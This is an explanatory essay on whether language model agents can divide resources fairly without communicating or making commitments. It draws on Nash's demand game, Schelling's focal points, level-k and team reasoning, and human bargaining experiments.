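# Can language model agents coordinate on fair divisions without communication or shared commitments?

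## The problem of dividing something without talking

A demand game is a simple model of bargaining in which two players each name a share of a fixed amount, at the same moment and without talking. If the two shares add up to no more than the amount, each player gets the share they named. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Suppose the amount is 100 units. If both ask for 50, both get 50. If one asks for 60 and the other for 50, the demands total 110 and both get nothing. If both ask for 40, both get 40 and the remaining 20 units go to nobody.

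The game comes from the mathematician John Nash, who set out in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950) to model the steps of a negotiation as a non-cooperative game, where each player chooses alone and nobody enforces a joint plan. Economists have used his demand game to represent bargaining ever since, and researchers now give it to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes a version with 100 tokens and the same rules as above.

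Play can go wrong in two ways. Demands that add up to more than there is end in an impasse, and demands that add up to less leave value unclaimed. A player who asks for less makes an impasse less likely but leaves more unclaimed when the demands are compatible. Avoiding impasse is therefore easy if that is the only goal. Two players who each ask for one of 100 units will never clash, but they will leave 98 unclaimed.

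The disagreement payoff is what a player receives after an impasse. It is zero for both players in the example, but it need not be. Suppose one player has a fallback worth 20 and the other has none. An impasse then destroys 80 of the 100 units. These 80 units are the surplus, the whole amount minus both disagreement payoffs. "Equal" now has two natural readings. The equal split gives each player 50. The equal-surplus split gives each player their disagreement payoff plus half the surplus, which comes to 60 and 40. If the player with the fallback asks for 60 and the other asks for 50, they reach an impasse, even though each request is fair under one of the two readings.

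### Why self-interest does not settle the demand

The standard tool for predicting play in such games is the Nash equilibrium. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) defines it as a prediction of what each player will do, in which each player's choice is the best available to them given the others' predicted choices. If everyone believed a prediction without this property, at least one player would have reason to deviate from it.

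In the demand game, nearly every efficient pair of demands is an equilibrium. If the demands are 70 and 30 and the first player raises theirs to 71, the total is 101 and their payoff falls from 70 to zero. If they lower it to 69, they get 69. The second player likewise loses by changing a demand of 30. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, gives the general argument that any pair of demands is an equilibrium if it uses up the whole amount and leaves each player at least as well off as disagreement would. With zero disagreement payoffs, that covers every pair adding up to exactly 100. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, lists 50–50, 70–30, 80–20 and 50.55–49.45 among them. It is also a wasteful equilibrium for both players to demand all 100, since each player's demand leaves nothing for the other to claim and neither can do better by changing alone.

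A self-interested player wants to ask for exactly what the other leaves, but can't easily tell how much that will be, because the other is trying to work out the same thing. Crawford concludes that a coordination problem is central to bargaining, and that players' beliefs about each other are the main influence on the outcome. Theorists have proposed several rules for picking one equilibrium from the many, but such a rule only helps players who expect each other to use it.

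### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) that people who cannot talk can often coordinate on a focal point, an outcome that they expect each other to expect because it stands out. In one of his examples, two army commanders who cannot communicate each want as much ground as possible, but neither wants a battle. Each must order troops to a line on the map, and if the lines overlap, the troops will fight. Each commander notices a river on the map and supposes that the other has noticed it too, so both stop there, even if the river leaves one of them with the poorer land. Schelling asks, "If not here, where?", because a commander who resents this has no other line at which he could count on finding his opponent.

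He tried the problem on an informal sample. Nearly two-thirds drew their line exactly along the river, and the 15 people who did not drew 14 different lines. (His commanders face a stricter test than players in a demand game, because he also treats a gap between the lines as leading to a clash. Modest demands only waste something.)

Schelling also posed the demand game, with $100 to divide, and 36 of 40 people claimed $50. Two of the other four claimed $49 and $49.99. If these 40 people were paired at random, at least nine in ten pairs would have compatible demands.

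Schelling doubted that fairness explains the even split. He thought the split was arbitrary, a matter of mathematical simplicity, and fair only in the sense that the players have no facts by which to judge it unfair. To test this, he added such facts in a tax problem. Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 must cover a $25 tax between them. Each writes down a share without consulting the other, and if the shares fall short, each pays the full $25. The logic is the same as in the $100 game, but 5 of 6 people in the richer role and 7 of 10 in the poorer role chose $15 and $10, in proportion to income. When Schelling added details about family sizes and spending habits, most people went back to dividing the tax evenly. His samples were tiny and he called them unscientific, but they raise the most important difficulty here, that the equal split may guide both sides only when nothing about their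 positions suggests a different one.

Ideas of justice can guide the choices of even entirely selfish people, provided they share those ideas. Myerson illustrates this with a game in which two people each choose whether to claim an asset worth 99 or defer. If both claim, they fight and each lose 1. In one equilibrium the first player claims and the second defers, and in another they swap roles. In a third, each claims with probability 99%, so they fight about 98% of the time and gain nothing on average. If both have the same idea of whose asset it is, they can use it to settle on one of the first two equilibria. The player who defers may regret going without, but deferring is still better than fighting when the other is going to claim.

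### Two kinds of cue

*Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) separates the cues that make an outcome stand out into two kinds. A payoff-based cue is a feature of the payoffs, such as equality or the largest total. A label-based cue is a feature, such as a name, that doesn't affect the payoffs. If two strategies are called "heads" and "tails", people may pick heads because it comes first in the phrase "heads or tails". If the players are called "King" and "Duke", both may expect the King to get the larger share.

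Most experimenters testing Schelling's idea use labels, because people may like equality for its own sake. Isoni and colleagues illustrate this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division, the other accepts or rejects it, and rejection leaves both with nothing. Half is often the most common offer. That could be focal-point reasoning, but proposers may also dislike unequal outcomes, feel guilty about letting others down, or follow a social norm. Hardly anyone has such feelings about the word "heads", so if changing a label changes what people choose, by far the most likely explanation is that they want to coordinate.

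A player may demand 50 because it prefers equality or because it expects the other player to demand 50. Between players in equal positions, the motive perhaps does not matter, since the demand is the same. If the positions change, a player who prefers equality may still ask for half, but a player who relied on an expectation will change its demand when that expectation changes. Results from the symmetric game therefore cannot show which motive a player has.

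### What the two conditions rule out

"Without communication" means that neither player sends the other a message before both have made their demands. This rules out offers, threats and even one-way announcements, which can be enough to decide the division. In Schelling's example, a parachutist radios that he will stay where he is and that his receiver is broken, so his partner has to do all the walking. "Without shared commitments" means that neither player has made the other a binding promise, and that they have not agreed to follow any rule, such as "split everything evenly".

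Even without communication or shared commitments, both players know the amount and the rules of the game. They may share a culture or, if they are language models, have learned from much of the same text. Each may also follow a private rule or one set by its owner, but neither can be sure that the other follows the same rule. Economists call it tacit coordination when players make matching choices under these conditions.

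Software agents that run on language models are good at exchanging messages, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) expects them to face fewer situations where they must divide something without communicating, except when decisions must be made in a split second or communication would take too many resources. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, describes a hospital ward where monitors, pumps and ventilators from different makers share one wireless channel, and each device must decide by itself whether to transmit.

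Agents working in separate containers on one computer are by default unaware of each other, as Zou, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ToolSched*. In their experiment with the model GLM-5.2, 75 tasks ran at once on a machine with 4 GB of memory, and 11 failed because the agents together needed more memory than the machine had. Reserving each task's peak requirement in advance let all 75 finish, but it took about twice as long and left most of the memory idle. The agents were not bargaining, but the failures resemble incompatible demands, and the idle memory resembles unclaimed value.

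Agents probably lack shared commitments more often than they have them. *MPAC* (2026) observes that the main protocols for connecting agents assume one person or organisation controls all of them. That assumption fails when two owners' agents can edit the same code, because neither owner has authority over the other's agent. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) considers companies that train their negotiating systems separately and deploy them without coordinating, so each system may have its own idea of a fair outcome.

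Agents working in parallel already show signs of trouble coordinating. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) replayed 747 pairs of code changes that AI agents had proposed over the same period, and found conflicting edits in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent product and 41.7% of pairs from different ones. This evidence is suggestive at best, because overlapping edits are not rival claims to a fixed sum and the two groups of pairs may differ in other ways. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant because agents of different users had to share resources such as a compute budget or the money for a group food order. In all four of its settings, the group did worse than a single agent serving everyone. But agents in the food-order setting had messages to read, so that setting doesn't test division without communication.

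### The version with two splits

Many experiments strip the demand game down to two possible divisions. The result is the battle of the sexes, a game in which both players want to match but each prefers a different match. In one telling, a couple must meet for dinner and cannot reach each other. Both would rather eat together than alone, but she prefers pizza and he prefers curry. With 100 units and two permitted splits, the payoffs to Row and Column look like this:

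| | Column names 60 for Row, 40 for Column | Column names 40 for Row, 60 for Column |
|---|---|---|
| **Row names 60 for Row, 40 for Column** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |
| **Row names 40 for Row, 60 for Column** | 0, 0 | 40, 60 |

Both matches are equilibria, and no equal split is available. The two players are in the same position apart from their labels, which makes the game useful for studying labels. If the players were indifferent between the two matches, this would be a pure coordination game, which people find much easier.

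In the battle of the sexes, two players who each name the split that favours the other get nothing, whereas in the full demand game two demands for 40 would give each player 40. Failure rates from one game therefore do not carry over directly to the other.

Schelling's version paid the first player $3 and the second $2 if both chose heads, and the reverse if both chose tails. Heads was chosen by 16 of 22 people in the first role and 15 of 22 in the second. Schelling judged that they had done substantially better than chance. Pairing their answers at random gives a match 58% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips, so "substantially" seems too strong.

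Stastny and colleagues add a variant in which matching on the first option gives the players 4 and 1, and matching on the second gives them 2 each. Players who both want to be fair can still fail to match, because the first option has the larger total and the second is better for whoever does worse.

### Counting the failures

We can test whether agents manage fair divisions under these conditions by asking two more precise questions, how often their demands are incompatible and how much they lose. The share of pairs that end in impasse answers the first. For the second, Isoni and colleagues report efficiency, which is the sum of the players' expected payoffs as a share of the available surplus.

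We need both the impasse rate and efficiency to see why a population loses value. If everyone asks for 40 out of 100, no pair reaches an impasse, and efficiency is 80%. If nine people in ten ask for 50 and the tenth asks for 60, 19% of random pairs reach an impasse, and efficiency is 81%. The losses are almost the same, but everyone in the first population needs to ask for more, while the minority in the second needs to ask for less.

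Both figures also depend on which models play each other. A language model that always asks for 60 does well against one that always asks for 40, but gets nothing in self-play, where it faces a copy of itself. A good score in self-play is weak evidence about cross-play, where the opponent is a different model, because copies may agree merely because they are copies. The number of rounds also matters. After the first round, each player has seen the other's demand and can adjust to it, so only the opening demands show what the players expected of each other based on the game alone.

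## What theory predicts players will demand

Whether asking for half is a good choice depends on what the other player is likely to ask for. Take the game with 100 units and disagreement payoffs of zero, and suppose a player is deciding between 50 and 60. Let p be the chance that the other player asks for 40 or less, and q the chance that they ask for more than 40 and up to 50. A demand of 60 succeeds only against a demand of 40 or less, so it earns 60p on average. A demand of 50 succeeds against anything up to 50, so it earns 50(p + q). Asking for 50 is better when 50(p + q) is greater than 60p, which simplifies to

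q > p/5.

This condition is easy to meet. A player should prefer 50 to 60 even if they think the other is four times as likely to ask for 40 or less as to ask for between 40 and 50. In Schelling's $100 problem, at least 38 of the 40 people claimed between $49 and $50. That means q was at least 0.95, and anything above 0.01 would have been enough.

The equal split must also be better than asking for less. Let r be the chance that the other player asks for more than 50 and up to 60. A demand of 40 also succeeds against those players and earns 40(p + q + r), so 50 is better than 40 only when r is less than (p + q)/4. If nobody asks for more than 60, this means that fewer than one opponent in five can ask for more than half. It therefore takes far fewer greedy opponents than generous ones to make 50 a worse demand than the alternative.

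A disagreement payoff changes the choice between 50 and 60 because the player has less to lose from an impasse. If the player gets d after an impasse, a successful demand of 50 gains them 50 − d, and a successful demand of 60 gains them 60 − d. Demanding 50 is then better only if q > 10p/(50 − d). With d = 40, this becomes q > p, a threshold five times as high as with d = 0. Once d reaches 50, an equal split leaves the player no better off than an impasse.

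### When both players randomise

In the battle of the sexes, players cannot demand an equal split. Each player gets L from matching on their own favourite and a smaller amount, S, from matching on the other's. If nothing suggests whose favourite to choose, the natural benchmark is the mixed equilibrium, in which each player randomises with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between the two options.

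Suppose each player insists on their favourite with probability m and otherwise gives way. A player who insists gets L only if the other gives way, which averages L(1 − m). A player who gives way gets S only if the other insists, which averages Sm. The two averages are equal when m = L/(L + S).

The players match when exactly one of them insists, which has probability 2m(1 − m), or 2LS/(L + S)². Each player's expected payoff is LS/(L + S). With payoffs of 10 and 5, each insists two-thirds of the time, they match 44% of the time, and each expects 3.33, which is less than the smaller share of 5. The expected payoff is below S for any L and S, because it equals S multiplied by L/(L + S), which is less than one. Both players would therefore do better by following any shared cue, even the one who got the smaller share.

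The match rate falls as the gap between the shares widens, from 48% with shares of 60 and 40 to 18% with 90 and 10. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey of how people reason in unfamiliar games, points out that the rate approaches zero as the ratio of L to S grows.

The full demand game also has equilibria of this kind, even though the equal split is available. In one that Rasmusen mentions, both players mix between demanding 30 and 70. A demand of 30 always succeeds and a demand of 70 succeeds only against 30, so the two have the same expected payoff when each player demands 70 four-sevenths of the time. The players then reach an impasse in about a third of games, and each expects to earn 30. A player who switched to 50 alone would expect only about 21, because 50 succeeds against 30 but not against 70. Demanding half is a good reply only when the other player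 is fairly likely to demand half or less.

### Two fair divisions of the same 100 units

Now suppose the disagreement payoffs are 40 and 0. The player with 40 is the favoured player, in the terminology of Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*. The surplus is 60, so the equal-surplus split gives the favoured player 40 + 30 = 70 and the other player 30. The equal split gives them 50 each. If each player asks for their share under one of these two rules, the payoffs are as follows, with the favoured player's first:

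| | Other player asks for 30 | Other player asks for 50 |
|---|---|---|
| **Favoured player asks for 70** | 70, 30 | 40, 0 |
| **Favoured player asks for 50** | 50, 30 | 50, 50 |

When the favoured player asks for 70 and the other asks for 50, the demands total 120. The favoured player falls back on 40, the other gets nothing, and the surplus of 60 is lost. If each player is equally likely to use either rule, this happens a quarter of the time. In another quarter of cases, each player uses the rule that is worse for them, and 20 units go unclaimed. The average loss is 20 units, or a third of the surplus, even though both players always follow a recognisable rule of fairness.

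Players like these apply a rule without considering what the other will demand, and they would behave differently if they did consider it. A favoured player who thought the other equally likely to demand 30 or 50 would expect 55 from demanding 70 and be certain of 50 from demanding 50. Another player who thought the favoured player equally likely to demand 50 or 70 would expect 25 from demanding 50 and be certain of 30 from demanding 30. Both should therefore use the equal-surplus rule, which gives them compatible demands of 70 and 30.

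### Which division the standard theories select

Nash had also proposed a general solution to bargaining problems, and economists use the demand game, among others, to support it. But a game with many equilibria cannot support any one division until something selects among them, as Kamijo (2023) observes in *A note on the risk dominance of the Nash demand game*.

Kamijo uses John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's criterion of risk dominance. It selects the equilibrium with the largest "basin of attraction", roughly the range of initial beliefs from which players who keep choosing their best replies will end up there. In the example, the favoured player expects to do better by asking for 70 than for 50 if they think there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will ask for 30. The other player expects to do better by asking for 30 than for 50 if they think there is more than a two-in-five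 chance that the favoured player will ask for 70. Asking for their share of the 70/30 division is therefore better under two-thirds of the favoured player's possible beliefs and three-fifths of the other's, so that division risk-dominates the equal split.

The reason is that the players stand to lose different amounts. The favoured player risks 10 to gain 20 by asking for 70 instead of 50, while the other player risks 30 to gain 20 by asking for 50 instead of 30.

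Nash's solution is the division with the largest Nash product, which is one player's gain over their disagreement payoff multiplied by the other's. The product is 10 × 50 = 500 for the equal split and 30 × 30 = 900 for the equal-surplus split. No other division has a larger product, because the two gains always add up to 60 and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Anbarci and Feltovich note that risk dominance in the demand game means maximising the same product, so the two theories always predict the same division.

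When players divide 100 units, both theories give the favoured player half the sum of 100 and the difference between the disagreement payoffs. With disagreement payoffs of 40 and 0, this is (100 + 40)/2 = 70. Each extra unit in a player's own disagreement payoff raises that player's predicted share by half a unit, and each extra unit in the opponent's lowers it by half a unit. Under the equal split, both effects are zero. Risk aversion doesn't explain a response that weak, because Anbarci and Feltovich report that under the two standard ways of modelling it, theory still predicts effects whose sizes add up to at least one unit.

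Nash chose among the equilibria by supposing that the players are slightly unsure how much there is to divide. The chance that their demands fit, h, then falls gradually as the total demanded rises, instead of dropping from one to zero just above 100. A player who asks for one more unit gets it with probability h, but also raises the risk of losing their whole gain over disagreement. The two effects balance when the player's gain equals h divided by the rate at which h falls as the total rises. Since h depends only on the total, both players face the same h and the same rate, so their gains must be equal. As the uncertainty shrinks towards zero, the total approaches 100, and equal gains again mean 70 and 30. Crawford describes the argument as a forerunner of later theories that test an equilibrium by assuming players sometimes make small mistakes.

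This result depends partly on how Nash modeled the uncertainty. The smoothed game leads to equal gains because it treats the two demands alike, which is a kind of symmetry assumption. If one player's demand raised the risk of impasse twice as fast as the other's, that player would end up with half the other's gain.

Rasmusen reaches an even division in a related way. In his model, each player chooses how tough to be, and being tougher increases both that player's share and the chance that bargaining breaks down, leaving both with nothing. The player with the larger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough, which moves the shares towards 50–50. But a theory can select a fair division without making an impasse unlikely. In Rasmusen's simplest example, bargaining breaks down half the time in equilibrium, though he shows that a different formula can make the risk arbitrarily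 small.

Some doubt that risk dominance describes how people think. *Structural Models* takes an example from the economist Lawrence Summers, in which investors each earn $1 if they stay in and their borrower survives, lose $10 if they stay in and the borrower fails, and break even if they withdraw. Risk dominance selects mass withdrawal both when a single withdrawal would make the borrower fail and when the borrower can survive losing a third of the investors, though Summers thought staying in was much more robust in the second case.

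A bigger difficulty is that two players who have made no agreement may not know the same theory. A favoured player gains nothing from knowing Harsanyi and Selten's theory if the other player knows only the equal split. In evolutionary models, a population can also settle on the equal split through trial and error, but strangers playing a single round have no such history to draw on.

If players think either rule might apply, they may randomise between them. In the mixed equilibrium of the 40-and-0 example, the favoured player asks for 70 two-fifths of the time and the other player asks for 50 two-thirds of the time. They reach an impasse in 27% of games. The favoured player expects 50 and the other expects 30, so each gets on average what the less favourable of the two rules would give them for certain. In 1985 the economist Alvin Roth proposed an explanation of this type for why people fail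 to agree even when they know everything about the situation. He suggested that players consider only the few divisions that some norm of fairness picks out, which reduces the demand game to a small one like that in the table above. According to Crawford, Roth's model came close to the disagreement rates in earlier bargaining experiments, but a larger experiment later showed that it did not fully explain how those rates vary.

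### Level-k reasoning

Risk dominance and the Nash product do not use labels, so they cannot explain why people choose heads over tails. Two other theories can, but they differ considerably on what a focal point is.

Level-k reasoning starts from level 0, which Crawford (2008), in *Modeling Behavior in Novel Strategic Situations via Level-k Thinking*, defines as the way an unthinking player would react to the game. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player the best reply to level 1, and so on. Most people appear to reason at level 1 or 2. Hardly anyone is at level 0, which matters mainly because level-1 players expect everyone else to act that way. On this view, an outcome is focal because people expect others to be drawn to it without thinking.

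The theory is attractive because it requires little reasoning from the players. They stop after a step or two, whereas in an equilibrium each player's prediction depends on the other's. The theory also predicts how often players will fail to coordinate, and in what way.

Level-k reasoning can produce the equal split even when players have no interest in fairness. Suppose a level-0 player is equally likely to ask for any amount from 0 to 100. A demand of x then succeeds with probability (100 − x)/100 and earns x(100 − x)/100 on average, which is highest at x = 50, so a level-1 player asks for 50. The best reply to 50 is 50, so every higher level also asks for 50.

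With disagreement payoffs of 40 and 0, the same assumption leads two level-1 players to the impasse in the table. The favoured player's expected gain is now (x − 40)(100 − x)/100, which is highest at 70, while the other player's calculation is unchanged and still gives 50. Two level-2 players each expect the other to make a level-1 demand and ask only for the remainder, so the favoured player asks for 50 and the other for 30, which leaves 20 unclaimed. Demands add up to 100 only when a level-1 player meets a level-2 player. If 70% of players are at level 1 and 30% at level 2, a mix that Crawford considers close to most estimates, 49% of pairs reach an impasse.

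That prediction depends heavily on what the theory assumes about level-0 players. Suppose the level-0 favoured player never asks for less than 40, and is equally likely to ask for anything from 40 to 100. The level-1 player in the weaker role should then ask for 30, and players at every level above 0 coordinate on 70/30, the equal-surplus split. This small change in the assumed instinct replaces frequent failure with perfect agreement. Crawford acknowledges that the choice of level 0 is the main issue in defining a level-k model. It is also the best reason to be cautious about the theory, which can accommodate too many results unless there is separate evidence about players' instincts.

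In the battle of the sexes, a level-1 player expects the other to choose at random and so insists on their own favourite, while a level-2 player gives way. If a fraction v of players insists, the match rate is 2v(1 − v), which is at most one half and is 42% for the mix of levels above. *Structural Models* calls such coordination an accidental by-product of differences in how far people think ahead. It can still produce more matches than the mixed equilibrium, in which players match 18% of the time when the shares are 90 and 10.

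Labels affect players' choices through level 0. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), by Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, proposes an account of this kind. In Crawford's worked example, two players each choose X or Y, and X stands out more. If both players get $5 for matching on either label, level 0 is more likely to choose X than Y, and every higher level chooses X.

Now suppose a match on X pays the first player $5 and the second $5.10, with the amounts reversed for Y. Assume that a level-0 player chooses the label that pays them more with probability b, which is slightly above one half. The first player, at level 1, expects 5b from choosing X and 5.10(1 − b) from choosing Y, so they choose X, the label that pays them less, if b is above 0.505. By the same reasoning, the second player chooses Y, so their choices don't match.

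If the larger payoff is $6, giving way is worthwhile only when b is above 0.545. For any b between 0.505 and 0.545, level-1 players are too accommodating when the payoffs differ by 10 cents and too stubborn when they differ by a dollar. Level-2 players do the opposite in each case. With the same 70/30 mix, the predicted match rate is 100% when the payoffs are equal and 42% whenever they differ.

### Team reasoning

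In team reasoning, each player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what they will do?" *Structural Models* quotes a definition by Bardsley and colleagues, in which each player looks for the rule that would be best for every player if everyone used it, and then follows it.

Team reasoning can explain how two players who have to match on heads or tails might settle on one, which best replies alone cannot. Each player's best reply is whatever they expect the other to choose, so neither has a reason to start with heads or tails. A level-k theorist has to assume that players instinctively lean towards heads. A team reasoner can see that "choose the one that stands out" is a rule both players could find independently, and that they would both do well by following it, even if neither feels drawn to the label that stands out.

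The argument also applies to the symmetric demand game. If nothing distinguishes the players and both follow the same rule, they will demand the same amount, and the most they can both get is 50. Level-k reasoning also predicts 50, so a demand of 50 in this game is not evidence for one theory over the other.

When slightly unequal payoffs put players' interests in conflict, team reasoning predicts that a good label still helps them coordinate, while level-k reasoning predicts that coordination collapses. With $5 and $5.10 at stake, a team reasoner would ignore the 10 cents and choose X, since a sure $5 is far better than the roughly $2.52 each player expects in the mixed equilibrium.

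The predictions of team reasoning and level-k reasoning differ even more clearly in a game with three options. Suppose the players receive 10 and 9 if both choose the first option, 9 and 10 if both choose the second, and 9 each if both choose the third, and no option's label stands out. Team reasoners should all choose the third option, because the first two are mirror images and only the third is unique. In the level-k account, nobody above level 0 chooses it, because another option always has a higher expected payoff against the opponent they expect. The third option is also the only equal one, and its total payoff is one unit lower than that of the others. Team reasoning thus gives players a reason to choose an equal division even if they don't care about equality.

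*Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) adds a case in which each player knows only their own payoffs. A level-k reasoner takes whatever is worth more to them. A player looking for a focal point ignores their own payoffs, because the other player doesn't know them, and relies on a cue that both can see.

Team reasoning is weakest when the players have a lot to disagree about. In the 40-and-0 example, "ask for half" and "ask for your disagreement payoff plus half the surplus" would each work perfectly if both players used it. But the favoured player does better under the equal-surplus rule and the other player does better under the equal split, so no rule is best for both. *Structural Models* makes the general point that the definition only works where payoff differences are negligible. Schelling would reply that sensible players discipline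 themselves to accept the smaller share when a cue points that way. That is sound advice when there is one cue, but it doesn't help when two ideas of fairness compete.

Level-k reasoning and team reasoning may describe different situations. Isoni and colleagues built a model in which every player can use both but uses only one at a time, and is less likely to look for a focal point when interests conflict. They also cite a study by van Elten and Penczynski that found more level-k reasoning in the battle of the sexes and more team reasoning in pure coordination games.

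### Why identical copies can fail

A language model in self-play faces an opponent that reasons exactly as it does, which is an advantage in the symmetric demand game. If two copies receive the same description of the game and neither chooses at random, they will make the same demand, so the only possible outcomes are equal pairs, such as 40 and 40 or 60 and 60. The best of these is 50 and 50, and a model that knew it was facing a copy of itself could work this out without estimating p or q and without any norm of fairness. However, identical reasoning guarantees only equal demands, which can still add up to more than the total available.

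In the battle of the sexes, the players have different roles, and they coordinate only if one insists while the other gives way. If both copies reason "I take my favourite", they choose different options and get nothing, and the same happens if both defer. These are the extremes of the formula 2v(1 − v), where v is one or zero and the match rate is zero. *Structural Models* notes that the accidental coordination in level-k theory would not happen if everyone thought alike, and copies are the clearest case of players who think alike.

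Copies can succeed if their shared rule refers to something that both can identify. If the rule is "Row gets its favourite", both copies know which of them is Row, so one insists and the other gives way. The rule "I get my favourite" fails because "I" means a different player to each copy. Isoni and colleagues similarly argue that people cannot arrange to do different things if they can tell the players apart only as "me" and "other".

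Language models usually generate answers with some randomness, which helps a little because two copies may choose differently. If each insists with probability m, independently of the other, their match rate peaks at 50%, when m = 1/2. With payoffs of 10 and 5, each then expects 3.75, which is more than the 3.33 of the mixed equilibrium. But against an opponent that chooses by coin flip, insisting is worth 5 and giving way only 2.50, so a copy that expects such an opponent will insist. The other copy will do the same for the same reason, and both will get nothing.

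The same problem arises in the 40-and-0 example. A language model that always asks for half, or always asks for its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus, never makes demands incompatible with those of its own copy. But a language model might use whichever of these rules gives it more in its role. It will then ask for 70 as the favoured player and 50 as the other, and reach an impasse in every game it plays against itself. Players who pick one of the two rules at random reach an impasse in only a quarter of their games.

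## Experiments with people: when a neutral cue points to one division

People coordinate well using labels when their interests don't conflict. When Schelling asked people to match on heads or tails, 36 of 42 chose heads, so two randomly chosen respondents would match about 75% of the time. Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden confirmed in 1994 that paid participants also coordinate well this way, and Isoni and colleagues note in their review that other experimenters have widely replicated the finding.

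Mehta and her coauthors also devised a way to study why people make the choices they do. Participants first pick any item they like from a list, then earn money for guessing what a partner picked. Researchers compare these picks and guesses with the choices people make when they are trying to match. If people choose whatever they think others would pick freely, their choices should resemble the guesses. If they look for a rule that would work for both players, they may choose an item that few people would pick freely.

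Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) used this method in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* to show that people can fail to use a cue even when their interests agree. Students earned $5 for choosing the same item as an unseen partner. When the items were the minor presidents James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce and the Chinese city Tianjin, 64% chose Tianjin, the odd one out. When all three names were famous (Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Shanghai), only 38% chose Shanghai, and pairs matched about as often as if they had chosen at random. Yet people could see that Shanghai was the odd one out, since 92% of another group selected it when the task was to agree on which item was different.

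### A disagreement over ten cents

In the experiment behind *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, each player chose between two divisions of money called X and Y, as in the level-k example above. The review by Isoni and colleagues gives the results, where the match rate is the chance that two players drawn at random choose the same division:

| Payoffs from a match | Players choosing X | Match rate |
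|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 64% |
| $5.10 and $5 | 52% | 38% |
| $6 and $5 | 48% | 46% |
| $10 and $5 | 48% | 47% |

In all three games with unequal payoffs, people matched less often than the 50% they would have averaged by tossing coins. A player could expect to earn about $3.20 when payoffs were equal, but only about $1.92 when they differed by 10 cents, even though slightly more money was available. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2025), in *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, point out that once interests conflicted, players did almost no better with the labels than without them.

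The reason pairs failed to coordinate depended on the size of the payoff gap. With $5.10 at stake, players who would earn more from X chose it less often than players who would earn less from it, and many pairs failed because both players gave way. With $6 or $10 at stake, pairs failed because most players in both roles chose the division that paid them more.

Level-k reasoning predicts this reversal for level-1 players. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich proposed their level-k account to explain these results, so its fit with them is not an independent test of the theory. But the reversal is real, because it also appears in later experiments with a different design.

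Melanie Parravano and Odile Poulsen tested whether people take more care when they have more to lose by repeating the games with all payoffs either divided by ten or tripled. Isoni and colleagues report that larger stakes made people choose the salient label more often in pure coordination games but not in the battle of the sexes. More money gives both players a stronger reason to match, but it also enlarges the difference between their favourite outcomes.

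### The bargaining table

Crawford's participants chose from a list of complete divisions, which is not how people usually bargain. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) designed a game in which players claim objects instead. Both players see the same nine-by-nine grid, the "bargaining table", with one player's base on the left and the other's on the right. Some squares contain discs, each marked with its value in pounds.

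Each player privately marks the discs they want to claim. If the players claim no disc in common, they have an agreement, and each earns the total value of the discs they claimed. If their claims overlap on even one disc, neither player earns anything, even from discs that only one of them claimed.

Suppose two discs are worth £6 and £5. A player who claims neither earns nothing, and a player who claims both will clash with the other player if that player claims either. The sensible choice is to claim one disc and hope the other player claims the remaining one, which makes this a battle of the sexes game. In the closeness version, each player's base is nearer to a different disc. In the neutral version, both discs lie in the middle column, equally far from the two players. Distance doesn't affect a disc's value, so standard theory predicts the same play in both versions.

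Each participant faced 24 layouts without learning what anyone else had claimed, so they could not adjust to their partner. The table below shows efficiency in the two-disc games. Efficiency here is nearly the same as the agreement rate, because two players who each claim a different disc use up the whole amount. The last column shows the match rate in the mixed equilibrium, from the formula given earlier.

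| Disc values | Neutral layout | Closeness cue | Mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 46.7% | 84.4% | 50.0% |
| 6:5 | 48.6% | 64.8% | 49.6% |
| 8:3 | 45.7% | 51.4% | 39.7% |
| 10:1 | 35.0% | 36.9% | 16.5% |

The cue still helps when the discs are unequal, but less as the gap widens. It adds 38 percentage points to the agreement rate when the discs are equal, 16 at 6:5 and 6 at 8:3. At 10:1 it adds only 2, which is not statistically significant. Even without a cue, people agreed 35% of the time at 10:1, twice as often as the mixed equilibrium predicts. This is closer to the 42% that level-k reasoning predicts when 70% of players insist and 30% give way.

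With four or eight discs, the table is more like the full demand game, because players can be cautious and leave some discs unclaimed. Participants did this by claiming the discs near the middle less often. The closeness cue again raised efficiency, including in layouts where the most equal division possible was 6:5. It also produced systematically unequal earnings, so many people accepted the smaller share when the cue assigned it to them, as Schelling had expected.

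### Why the cue worked better on the table

At 6:5, pairs on the table agreed 65% of the time, whereas only 46% of Crawford's pairs matched when the payoffs were $6 and $5. Isoni and colleagues (2025) suggest several reasons. Words such as "claim" and "agreement" may remind people of real bargaining. Closeness is also part of the act of claiming and links a particular player to a particular disc, which may suggest ownership, whereas X and Y are arbitrary names for finished options. Finally, players on the table look at what they themselves might take, rather than at two divisions that each show a winner and a loser.

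These reasons are plausible, but the cues also differed in strength. With equal payoffs, 76% of Crawford's participants chose X, whereas 84.4% efficiency on the table requires about 90% of players to claim the nearer disc. A stronger cue might have helped Crawford's participants coordinate too.

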